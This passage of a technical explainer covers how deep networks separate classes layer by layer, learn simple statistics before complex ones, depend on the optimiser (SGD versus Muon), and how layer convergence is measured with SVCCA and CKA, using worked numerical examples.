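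The linear part of a layer can't easily produce this decline. Doubling every activation in the table multiplies both spreads by four and leaves D unchanged, and He and Su note that linear transformations in general leave it roughly unchanged. The activation functions must therefore produce much of the decline. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) shows how training changes their effect in small ReLU networks that separate malignant from benign cases. It counts how often a ReLU switches on or off along straight lines between pairs of examples. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, training reduced the number of switches by 24% between malignant cases and by 22.5% between benign ones, but raised it by 19% between malignant and benign cases. The pattern held in all 50 splits of the data. The counts cover the whole network, so they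 don't show whether each layer contributes equally.

Equal contributions from each layer can make the final value of D less sensitive to disturbances. Two layers that each halve D reduce it to 25% of its starting value, as do two layers where one reduces D to a quarter and the other leaves it unchanged. If a disturbance raises each layer's factor by 0.01, the first network ends at 26.0% and the second at 26.3%. He and Su prove that equal factors always minimise this sensitivity if the disturbance is equally large in every layer, but they consider that condition improbable in practice.

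The law describes only part of what happens in deep networks:

- It emerges late. In the 20-layer network, it began to appear at epoch 100 and became clearer up to epoch 600. Before training, D may even increase from layer to layer.
- It holds in AlexNet and VGG networks, but in residual networks only from block to block.
- It disappears without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread over a batch.
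- It doesn't appear to hold in the language model BERT. He and Su suggest that BERT's layers learn features of tokens rather than of whole sentences.

The law also concerns the training images. Tzach and colleagues could classify about 99.9% of the training images correctly from layer 7 of VGG-16, compared with 93.1% of the test images. He and Su compared two networks with similar training accuracy, and the one that followed the law did better on new images (23.85% against 19.67%). This is only one comparison, and they note that some networks generalise well without following the law. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that too much separation can lead to overfitting, because features that carry over to new images require the classes to stay somewhat entangled.

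No one has fully explained the constant factor. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that a related measure falls at least geometrically across the layers of networks without activation functions. That measure divides the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance, so a linear layer can reduce it by shrinking directions that don't distinguish the classes. Such shrinking doesn't change He and Su's D, so the theorem doesn't directly explain their result.

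If training continues long after the network fits its training images, separation in the last layer can approach an extreme called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. According to *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), successive layers gather each class around its own mean until the last layer has almost no within-class variation left, so D is close to 0. Ten fully collapsed classes form ten points, so the activations vary in at most nine directions, however many units the layer has. He and Su's law appears earlier in training than neural collapse and also applies to the intermediate layers. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies neural collapse in a simpler setting.

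### The tunnel effect

In the example with cats and dogs, layer 3 made the classes more compact but didn't help to tell them apart. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found stretches of such layers in image classifiers. They attached a linear probe to every layer and found the point where the probe's accuracy reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

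On CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 4 of a 13-layer fully connected network, layer 7 of the 19-layer VGG-19 and layer 20 of the 34-layer ResNet-34. The researchers counted the directions in which each layer's activations varied noticeably (those with singular values above a thousandth of the largest). In the fully connected network and VGG-19, this count fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes. Activations within each class moved closer together and the class means moved apart, much as in neural collapse. In VGG-19, the count in the late layers fell close to ten within the first 75 training steps.

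The tunnel seems to consist of layers that the task doesn't need. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the fully connected network deeper, the extractor stayed the same length and only the tunnel grew. Shorter versions of VGG-19, trained from scratch, performed about as well as the original unless they were shorter than its extractor. The extractor was generally longer for tasks with more classes, but training VGG-19 on more images made little difference to its extractor's length.

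Networks with less spare depth have shorter tunnels. ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 didn't reach the 95% mark until layer 29. Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 had almost no tunnel on ImageNet, since probe accuracy still rose from 61% to 69% in the last block.

Compression becomes a problem when the network is used for a new task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes usually did best on the last layer before the tunnel, and their accuracy fell as the number of directions shrank. This also illustrates the difference between available and used information, because the network's training never required it to tell those CIFAR-100 classes apart.

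In another experiment, the researchers trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They then trained a new output layer for the first five classes, which reached 56.1% accuracy when placed after the tunnel and 74.4% when placed directly after the extractor. Swapping the tunnels from before and after the second task barely changed accuracy, so the tunnel compressed both sets of classes in much the same way. But a tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more.

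A trained network depends on its tunnel layers, although a network trained without them can do as well. When the researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their random starting values, accuracy dropped sharply, even though those weights had changed much less during training than the extractor's. The later layers and the output layer had adapted to the trained tunnel, and the reset tunnel gave them different inputs.

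### A hierarchy of synonyms

These measurements show when the classes become separable, but not what the layers do to separate them. In photographs, nobody knows the true hierarchy of parts, so it is hard to check whether the layers follow it. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, therefore invented data with a known hierarchy, the Random Hierarchy Model. It builds each input from its label through randomly chosen rules. A small example has two levels:

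```
class 1 = A B  or  C A        A = p q  or  r r
class 2 = B C  or  C B        B = q p  or  p r
                              C = r q  or  q q
```

To create an input of class 1, we might choose A B, then replace A with r r and B with q p, which gives r r q p. The pairs r r and p q are synonyms because both stand for A, so p q q p also belongs to class 1. No pair stands for two different features. Larger versions have L levels, m synonyms for each feature, and s symbols in each synonym, so the input is s^L symbols long.

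A network can discover the synonyms without seeing the rules, because two synonyms occur with any given label equally often. In the example, an input that starts with p q or r r always belongs to class 1. One that starts with q p or p r always belongs to class 2, and one that starts with r q or q q belongs to each class half the time. These frequencies sort the six pairs into A, B and C. If a layer then gives synonyms the same activations, the next layer receives a shorter input, A B instead of r r q p, and can group synonyms at the next level.

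Cagnetta and colleagues show that gradient descent performs this count in a simplified network. The first training step changes a neuron's response to a pair according to how much more or less often the pair occurs with each label than it would if it were spread evenly over the labels. With enough examples, two synonyms have nearly the same counts, so the neuron's responses to them change by nearly the same amount.

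The number of examples this requires is about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. One of their experiments used 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, 8 synonyms, pairs of symbols and 3 levels. Each class then has 8³ = 512 ways of producing the first pair, spread over 64 possible pairs. That is 8 per pair on average, and because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from this by about √8, or 35%. These differences are the signal. P training examples are spread over 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of class and pair, so each combination occurs about P/512 times, with a relative sampling error of 1/√(P/512). The error falls to 35% when P = 4,096, which is also what the formula gives. The rules can generate almost 17 million different inputs, so the network needs to see only about one in 4,000.

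In the experiments, the formula closely matched the number of training examples that deep convolutional networks needed. Networks with one hidden layer, and deep networks trained so that their features stayed almost fixed, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. When the researchers chose rules that left low-level patterns uncorrelated with the labels, deep networks also failed, and their accuracy often stayed near chance after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. In this setting, depth helps only if the network can learn features and the low-level patterns correlate with the labels.

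To test whether the layers group synonyms, the researchers replaced every group at one level with a random synonym and measured how much a layer's activations changed. They divided this change by the typical difference between the layer's activations for two unrelated inputs, so 0 means the replacement had no effect on the layer. In trained networks, replacements at the lowest level did not change activations in layer 2 and above, replacements at the second level did not change them in layer 3 and above, and so on.

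This gives the phrase "edges, then parts, then objects" a precise meaning. A layer that detects an eye responds in the same way to different arrangements of edges that form an eye, so the next layers don't need information about which arrangement was present. Each layer therefore contributes partly by discarding differences that don't matter for the label. Cagnetta and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data and found that the networks learned all levels at about the same amount of data. They didn't compare moments in a single training run, so the result doesn't show that early layers learn first.

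Photographs are less orderly than the data in this model. The same patch of fur can belong to a cat or a coat, and objects change position and size. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 should need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, in line with what modern networks need, but they had to assume 3 levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell gradually, without the steps we might expect if some layers handled edges, others parts and others objects. The model also doesn't easily explain the tunnel effect. Adding classes in the model requires more examples but no additional levels, whereas adding classes generally made the extractor longer in Masarczyk and colleagues' networks.

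## Which statistical patterns does a network learn first?

In the Random Hierarchy Model, deep networks depended on simple counts of symbol pairs. Photographs also contain both simple and complicated statistical patterns, and image classifiers seem to use the simple ones first.

### Means, covariances and higher orders

Suppose an image is a row of three pixels, each either bright (#, counted as +1) or dark (a dot, counted as −1). There are eight such images, and we can divide them into two classes in several ways:

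```
                      class 1                class 2
means differ          #..  #.#  ##.  ###     ...  ..#  .#.  .##
covariances differ    ...  ..#  ##.  ###     .#.  .##  #..  #.#
triples differ        ###  #..  .#.  ..#     ...  .##  #.#  ##.
```

In the top row, the left pixel is always bright in class 1 and always dark in class 2, so its mean is +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2. In the middle row, every pixel has a mean of 0 in both classes, but the left and centre pixels always match in class 1 and never match in class 2, so their covariance is +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2. In the bottom row, all the means and all the covariances between pixels are 0 in both classes. The classes differ only in the product of all three pixels, which is always +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2. Higher-order statistics are averages of products of three or more pixel values.

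In photographs, the mean captures features such as the blue background common in pictures of ships, and the covariances capture how similar nearby pixels are. Sharp outlines affect the higher-order statistics. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes natural images as smooth regions with abrupt changes at the boundaries of objects, and argues that networks must use correlations among more than two pixels to classify them.

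In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) conjectured that a classifier relies first on means, then on covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics, an order they call the distributional simplicity bias. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which takes gradient steps on small random batches of data.

For a single neuron that separates two classes, one can derive why it learns the class means before the covariances. While its weights are close to zero, the neuron gives nearly the same output for every input, so the error signal depends only on the label. The updates then add inputs from one class and subtract inputs from the other, and the weights come to point along the difference between the class means. As the weights grow, the output starts to vary with the input. The error signal now contains pixel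 values, and multiplying it by the input produces products of two pixels, which bring in the covariances. Suppose the class means differ equally in two pixels that are uncorrelated within each class, but the first pixel has a within-class variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. The difference in means gives both pixels the same weight, whereas the best classifier based on means and covariances gives the second pixel a quarter of the first's weight. Larger weights also bring in the curvature of the activation function, which adds products of four pixels.

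A single neuron finds a better direction for the boundary between the classes as it uses more of the statistics, but it doesn't learn a more complicated kind of function, because the boundary is always straight.

### Training on simplified copies

This derivation doesn't apply even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments on larger networks. They made artificial copies of the CIFAR-10 training set that preserved some of its statistics. They trained a ResNet-18 on the real set and on each copy, starting from the same weights each time, and measured its accuracy on real test images throughout training.

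| Training images | What they preserve | How long accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one Gaussian distribution per class | The mean and covariance of each class | About 50 steps |
| Images from one generative network per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics, more accurately | About 2,000 steps |

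The researchers wanted to add one order at a time, but any probability distribution with third-order structure also has higher-order structure, so they used generative networks for the later copies. At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set, and 2,000 steps make up about five of the 200 epochs.

For the first 50 steps, means and covariances are enough to match the accuracy of the network trained on real images. This doesn't prove that the network uses nothing else, because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. Refinetti and colleagues call for finer measures than accuracy.

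Random starting weights do not explain the sequence, because a ResNet-18 that started from weights trained on ImageNet went through the same sequence, only faster. Random weights could favour low-order statistics because a sum of many randomly weighted pixels tends towards a Gaussian distribution. The sequence also appeared in a small fully connected network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, so it is not specific to one architecture.

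Networks might instead move on to a more detailed Gaussian description before they use higher-order statistics. To test this, the researchers merged the ten classes into two groups, roughly animals and vehicles, and described the images with either two Gaussians or ten. A small convolutional network trained on real images began to outperform the versions trained on either Gaussian description at about the same time. Ten Gaussians improved on two only later, so the network trained on real images had probably started to use higher-order statistics when it began to outperform the others.

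### Editing and deleting statistics

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered or artificial ones, so the results describe normally trained networks. If a network at some checkpoint uses only means and covariances, it should classify cat pictures as dogs when they are given the means and covariances of dog pictures. It should also classify dog pictures just as accurately after all their higher-order statistics are removed.

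For a single pixel, the first edit is simple. If the pixel has mean m_A and standard deviation σ_A in class A, and m_B and σ_B in class B, its new value is

x' = m_B + (σ_B / σ_A) · (x − m_A)

If a pixel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in class A, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in class B, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.8, because each value is one standard deviation above its class mean. The full method uses matrices in place of these numbers, so that the covariances between pixels also match, and it changes the images as little as possible. A simpler version adjusts each pixel separately. When Belrose and colleagues used this version to give a photograph of a Pekinese the pixel statistics of goldfish pictures, the fur turned reddish, but the dog remained easy to recognise.

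On CIFAR-10, the researchers counted an answer as correct if the network chose the class whose statistics they had copied. A network that ignored the edit would score well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it would choose the original class. Edits to single pixels worked best around step 512. With edits to means and covariances, a ConvNeXt network's accuracy peaked at over 40% around step 1,024. Low-order statistics therefore had a strong influence early in training but didn't determine the answer for every image.

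For the deletion test, the researchers created the most random images that still had the chosen statistics. To keep little more than the means, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in images of a given class. To keep the covariances too, they used a Gaussian distribution. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on the images with independent pixels than on the Gaussian ones, as the conjecture predicts. On some datasets, networks early in training did better on images with independent pixels than on real ones. This may be because independent variations largely cancel when a network adds up thousands of pixels, whereas a real photograph can be too bright or too blue all over.

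Networks of different sizes had very similar curves. The researchers trained most of these networks with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and some with SGD to check that the results didn't depend on the optimiser.

### Why the loss curves are U-shaped

On images without higher-order statistics, a network's loss first falls and then rises, even though its loss on real images keeps improving. The network does not have to forget anything for this to happen. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "dog" from a colour cue and a texture cue, each worth +1 in real pictures of dogs. In the artificial pictures, the colour cue is still +1, but the texture cue is random and equally likely to be +1 or −1. With the usual loss for two classes, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the result is:

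| Stage of training | Weight on colour | Weight on texture | Loss on real dogs | Average loss on artificial dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Early | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Late | 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 1.07 |

The weight on colour is the same in the last two rows. The loss on artificial images rises because the classifier now relies on texture, which carries no information in those images. A rising loss therefore shows that the network has begun to use higher-order statistics, but it may still be using the simpler ones.

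By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial CIFAR-10 images was often below chance, while the loss on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST hardly rose. This fits the explanation, because means and covariances alone can produce recognisable digits, whereas the artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes.

Belrose and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low orders first. For an input with a single pixel x and mean μ, we can expand the average loss L as

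E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) · L''(μ) · E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) · L'''(μ) · E[(x − μ)³] + …

The second term contains the variance, the next contains the third-order statistic, and so on. The factors 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24 shrink quickly, so at the start of training the higher orders should have little effect on the loss, unless the derivatives are unusually large. Training can then increase the derivatives that go with useful statistics. The researchers suppose that it does so one order after another, but they don't prove it. The expansion also doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

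### Word sequences

The same definitions apply to text if we encode it with one number for every combination of position and token. The number is 1 if the token is at that position and 0 otherwise. The mean of the number for "the" at position 5 is the frequency of "the" at that position. The mean product of this number and the one for "dog" at position 6 is the frequency of "the dog" at those positions. Belrose and colleagues prove that, in general, the frequencies of n-grams (combinations of n tokens) are the nth-order statistics of text.

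They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. In one set of test sequences, tokens appeared at their usual frequencies but independently of their neighbours. In another, each token depended only on the one before it. On both sets, the loss reached a low point between about steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. The low point came earlier for the first set, again in line with the conjecture.

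Unlike in the image classifiers, the loss then fell again. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to infer the statistics of a sequence while processing it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, late checkpoints performed better towards the end of each sequence, where more preceding text was available, while the earliest checkpoints performed equally well at every position. This is correlational evidence for the explanation. In smaller models the loss tended to rise once more late in training, possibly because they had less capacity to retain the early statistics alongside later ones.

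On text based on three-token combinations, the loss flattened out for a while but never rose. The tests covered only neighbouring tokens, so they left out many second- and third-order statistics of text, such as those of patterns with gaps like "the … dog".

### Plateaus in a controlled model

In real data, we can't set the strength of each order separately. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, therefore built artificial data in which a different direction carries the information at each order. Inputs in one class are pure Gaussian noise. Inputs in the other class are

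x = β_m · m + √β_u · λ · u + S(√β_v · ν · v + z)

Here m, u and v are fixed random directions, z is noise, and the β values set the strength of each signal. The first term shifts the mean along m. In the second term, λ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which adds variance along u. In the last term, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the inputs form two clumps along v. The matrix S shrinks the inputs along v until their variance matches that of the noise class, so the clumps don't show up in the mean or the covariance.

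A network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons learned the mean first, then the covariance, then the clumps. After each sudden improvement, its error stayed nearly constant for a long time. The network needed about a million steps to start using the clumps, although they had the strongest signal (β_v = 10, compared with β_u = 5 for the covariance and β_m = 1 for the mean).

On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network improved smoothly, without such plateaus. In the artificial data, λ and ν were independent, whereas in photographs, properties of different orders are often correlated. For example, λ might describe which side of a picture is brighter and ν which way an edge in it faces. When Bardone and Goldt set ν to the sign of λ, the plateaus disappeared, and the network started to use the clumps after about 10,000 steps, a hundred times sooner. Their analysis also showed that merely making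 the directions u and v similar would not have had this effect.

We can see why in a single neuron. Let α_u and α_v measure how closely its weights line up with u and v. While both are small, they grow approximately as

dα_u/dt = 2c₁α_u + c₂α_v

dα_v/dt = c₂α_u + 4c₃α_v³

where c₂ is zero if λ and ν are independent. For inputs with 10,000 dimensions, a random start gives α values of about 0.01. If c₂ is zero, α_v grows in proportion to its cube, which is only 0.000001. If c₂ is positive, α_v also grows in proportion to α_u, which is 10,000 times larger. The neuron learns the covariance direction quickly, and this pulls its weights towards the clumps.

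Bardone and Goldt prove that the number of examples needed falls from roughly d³ to d · log² d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For the 128 dimensions in their simulations, these expressions give about 2 million and 3,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. The proofs cover a single neuron and data without the mean signal, so the evidence for networks with a hidden layer comes from simulations.

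### An order of patterns without an order of layers

None of these experiments looked at individual layers. Even if a network learns simple statistics first, its early layers don't necessarily learn them and finish before the others. One counterexample is a linear network with one hidden layer, which *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* solves completely for suitable starting weights.

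Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. The network can then learn only from Σ y xᵀ, the table that relates outputs to inputs. We can call each piece of this table's SVD a mode and its singular value s. Let a be the strength with which the first layer carries a given mode, and b the strength in the second layer. The whole network carries the mode with strength u = ab, and it has learned the mode when u reaches s. If the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes don't interfere with one another, and very small gradient steps give

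da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each layer's growth depends on the strength of the other, so if both start with small weights, both learn slowly at first. From the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, a² + b² is 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The time it takes to reach half strength from a starting value u₀ is

t = ln((s − u₀) / u₀) / (2s)

A mode that starts at u = 0.01 reaches half strength at t = ln(299) / 6, or about 0.95, if s = 3, and at t = ln(99) / 2, or about 2.30, if s = 1.

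| Time | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.80 |

At time 1.5 the network has almost finished learning the strong mode and has barely started on the weak one. The two layers learn each mode together. The equations imply that a² − b² never changes, so if a and b start equal, both remain equal to √u. At time 1, each layer has a strength of 1.31 for the strong mode and 0.26 for the weak one. Deeper linear networks whose layers start aligned and equally strong also learn stronger modes first, with all layers learning each mode together.

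Unequal starting weights make the layers learn at somewhat different paces. If a starts at 0.01 and b at 1, a mode with s = 1 ends with a = 0.79 and b = 1.27. When the first layer's weight, a, has covered half the distance to its final value, the second layer's weight, b, has covered only 28%. But neither weight can stop changing while the other still changes, because a² − b² stays fixed.

The solution also accurately describes learning that starts from small random weights. Simple nonlinear networks followed similar curves on the paper's task, though the researchers expect this to depend on the problem. Early layers in real networks may still settle first, but the order in which networks learn patterns would not be enough to explain this. Refinetti and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding by Fischer and colleagues that covariances dominate processing in the internal layers, while the input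 layers are also sensitive to higher-order statistics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early layers handled only the simplest statistics.

The modes depend on the labels, but the inputs alone can also produce an order. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed very wide linear networks with inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Early in training, the remaining error along a direction shrinks at every step by the factor

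1 − μ · d · L

where μ is the learning rate, L is the number of layers and d measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. If μL is 0.01, the error after 50 steps is 0.5% of its original size for d = 10 and 61% for d = 1. Labels don't appear in this factor. Convolutional networks also tended to learn images in an order related to these directions, especially early in training. When the researchers rescaled the data so that all directions varied equally, different networks agreed less about which images to learn first, but they still agreed to some extent.

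### Spectral bias

Networks also tend to fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. For example, a network learning sin(2πx) + sin(20πx) for x between 0 and 1 will typically fit the first term, which completes one cycle, before the second, which completes ten. As Hacohen and Weinshall recount, Rahaman and colleagues observed in 2019 that ReLU classifiers become more complex during training, and Basri and colleagues proved that simple networks fit low frequencies first.

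The frequencies here describe how the network's output changes as its input changes, whichever layers are responsible, rather than the frequencies within an image. A picture of fine stripes contains high frequencies, but the output of a detector for those stripes can change slowly as the stripes fade.

Spectral bias concerns the function that a network learns, while the distributional simplicity bias concerns the statistics of the data that it uses. Refinetti and colleagues' single neuron used statistics of increasing order while its boundary stayed straight, so a network can start using higher-order statistics without learning a more complex function. Assigning random labels to the same images makes the function to be learned vary rapidly, because neighbouring images often have different labels, but it doesn't change the directions in which the images vary most.

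### Muon and small batches

The linear network learns some modes before others because gradient descent takes larger steps along modes with larger gradients. Muon, an optimiser that has recently become common for training language models, removes this difference in step size. It applies SVD (in practice, a fast approximation) to each layer's update and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1.

In the linear example, a and b then grow at the same constant speed for every mode. If we set this speed to 1, both modes have strength u = (0.1 + t)² until they reach their targets. The weaker mode (s = 1) now finishes first, at t = 0.9, because its target is lower. The stronger mode (s = 3) finishes at t = 1.63.

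In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) showed that what a network learns can be affected when it no longer learns features one after another. They added to each MNIST image a pixel whose position revealed the digit, so a small convolutional network could use either the pixel or the handwriting. The network relied on the handwriting for much longer when trained with SGD than with Muon, which led it to use the pixel earlier and rely on it more by the end. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD, which learns the strongest feature first, learned the pixel first, and Muon became the better choice for recognising digits without it.

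In another test, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, it learned a shared representation that also worked for the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it fitted those 14 perfectly but did poorly on the rest.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) argues that small batches can restore sequential learning under Muon. Small batches make the gradient noisy, so Muon sometimes pushes a mode in the wrong direction, and it does so more often when the true gradient is small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A mode with a gradient of 3 gets a push of +1 in 62% of steps and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.24. With a gradient of 1, the average is 0.08. Both modes would get +1 at every step without noise, but with it, the mode with three times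 the gradient again learns about three times as fast.

In experiments, linear networks trained with Muon learned modes in parallel when each step used the full dataset, and one after another when each step used a small batch. The theoretical equations predict a weaker separation than the experiments showed, perhaps because they assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions.

In larger models, Jacobs and Burkholz measured the effective rank of the weights after training, an estimate of how many directions the weights use. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet had a lower effective rank when trained with smaller batches. In a language model with 162 million parameters, making the batch four times larger raised the total effective rank by only 0.3% to 0.6%. A lower rank is consistent with sequential learning, but it doesn't show the order in which the model learned its features.

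The two papers show that at least one kind of learning order, the order of modes or features, depends on the optimiser and the batch size. They aren't about means and covariances, so they don't settle whether Muon also disrupts the distributional simplicity bias.

### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise a different possibility in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on the science of training. Networks may simply learn whatever patterns occur most often, and the most common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be low-order and slowly varying. The paper doesn't test this idea.

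The linear network gives some support to the explanation based on frequency. Σ y xᵀ is a sum over training examples, so a pattern that occurs three times as often contributes three times as much to s, and the network learns it sooner. In text, frequency and order are also hard to separate, because a longer combination can never be more common than the shorter ones inside it. Every occurrence of "the dog barked", for example, contains "the dog". Either explanation could therefore account for the early low points of Pythia's loss on simplified text, and for the small subnetwork for word pairs that, according to Biderman and colleagues, language models form early in training.

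But frequency can't explain the order in which the network learned the signals in Bardone and Goldt's data. Every input in the class with signals contains all three, so they are equally frequent, yet the network learned the mean first and the clumps last. Frequency may influence when a network learns a particular pattern, but here the pattern's statistical order had a separate effect.

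## Which layers settle first?

To test whether early layers settle before late ones, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through every checkpoint and measure how closely each layer's activations resemble its activations at the end of training. This gives one similarity curve per layer. All the curves end at perfect similarity, because the last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. If convergence is bottom-up, the curves of the early layers level off first. The curves depend on which changes in the activations the similarity measure ignores.

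### SVCCA step by step

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, developed the method behind the best-known evidence for bottom-up convergence. The name stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. The method describes a neuron by the list of its activations over a set of inputs, and a layer by all the weighted sums of its neurons' lists. To compare two checkpoints of a layer, it takes four steps:

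1. Run the same inputs through both checkpoints and record one list of activations per neuron.
2. Apply SVD to each set of lists and keep the strongest directions until they account for 99% of the variance.
3. Find the weighted sum of directions from one checkpoint and the weighted sum from the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continue until one checkpoint has no directions left. This step is canonical correlation analysis, or CCA.
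4. Average the correlations.

Here are the activations of a layer with two neurons at two checkpoints:

```
           checkpoint A         checkpoint B
input      neuron 1  neuron 2   neuron 1  neuron 2
1              1         1          2         0
2              1        -1          0         2
3             -1         1          0        -2
4             -1        -1         -2         0
```

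In checkpoint B, neuron 1 is the sum of the two old neurons and neuron 2 is their difference. Half the sum of the new neurons therefore gives back the old neuron 1, and half their difference gives back the old neuron 2. CCA finds both combinations, so both correlations are 1. Comparing single neurons would suggest that the layer has changed considerably, because the two versions of neuron 1 have a correlation of only 0.71. The next layer could compensate for the change by adjusting its weights.

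The SVD step removes directions in which the activations hardly vary. CCA alone doesn't show whether a direction matters, because it rescales all directions to the same strength. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer with 50 useful directions and two other layers with 200 directions each. Both larger layers contain those 50, but their other 150 are noise in one and additional useful features in the other. Comparing the small layer with either larger one gives the same CCA result. Real layers do have many directions they don't need. The 25 most important SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron fully connected layer trained on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

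The method also needs more inputs than neurons. If a layer has as many independent neurons as there are inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can produce any list of activations, so every correlation is 1. This requirement is easier to meet when researchers compare a convolutional layer with itself, because they can treat each position in the feature map as another input. A hundred images with 16×16 feature maps then provide 25,600 activations per channel.

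### Projection-weighted CCA and CKA

The last step of SVCCA averages over the remaining directions, giving each the same weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of a layer's correlations with its final state kept changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. To see whether the network needed the directions that were still changing, they compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training, then tracked the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matching directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others quickly became uncorrelated with their earlier form. Since performance had levelled off, the unstable directions were probably noise.

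Their solution, projection-weighted CCA, replaces the plain average with

Σ α_i ρ_i, where α_i ∝ Σ_j |⟨h_i, z_j⟩|

Here ρ_i is the correlation of the i-th pair, h_i is the aligned direction (scaled to length 1), and z_j is the list of activations of neuron j. The weights α_i add up to 1, and a direction gets more weight if it makes up more of the neurons' output. In artificial data where two layers shared some directions and had unrelated noise in the rest, the plain average underestimated the shared part as the noise took up more directions, but the weighted average barely changed. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so the result can depend on which layer comes first.

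Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure that doesn't rescale the directions at all. It is called linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the activations minus each neuron's mean, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA can also be computed by comparing two tables that list how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues used similar tables. Reordering the neurons or doubling all activations doesn't change CKA, but doubling the activations of a single neuron does.

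CCA and CKA can give different scores even for a tiny layer. Suppose X contains the activations from checkpoint A above, and Y contains only the first neuron's activations from an earlier checkpoint, when the second neuron was still silent. The first neuron's activations are the same in both, so CCA finds one pair with a correlation of 1, and the mean is 1. For CKA, YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. The norm of XᵀX is √32, or 5.66, and that of YᵀY is 4. CKA is therefore 16 / (5.66 × 4), or 0.71.

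The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose the second neuron's activations are a quarter as large as the first's, and at the earlier checkpoint they were the same size as they are now but unrelated to their final pattern. SVCCA keeps both directions because the weaker one accounts for 6% of the variance. It then averages their correlations of 1 and 0, which gives a score of 0.5.

| Difference between the earlier checkpoint and the final state | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA |
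|---|---|---|---|
| The neurons carried the sum and difference of their final activations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of two equally strong neurons was silent | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The weaker of two neurons had an unrelated pattern | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.996 |

In the last row, SVCCA suggests that the layer is halfway to its final state, while CKA suggests that it is almost there. Which is right depends on whether the next layer needs the weak neuron, and neither measure takes the next layer into account.

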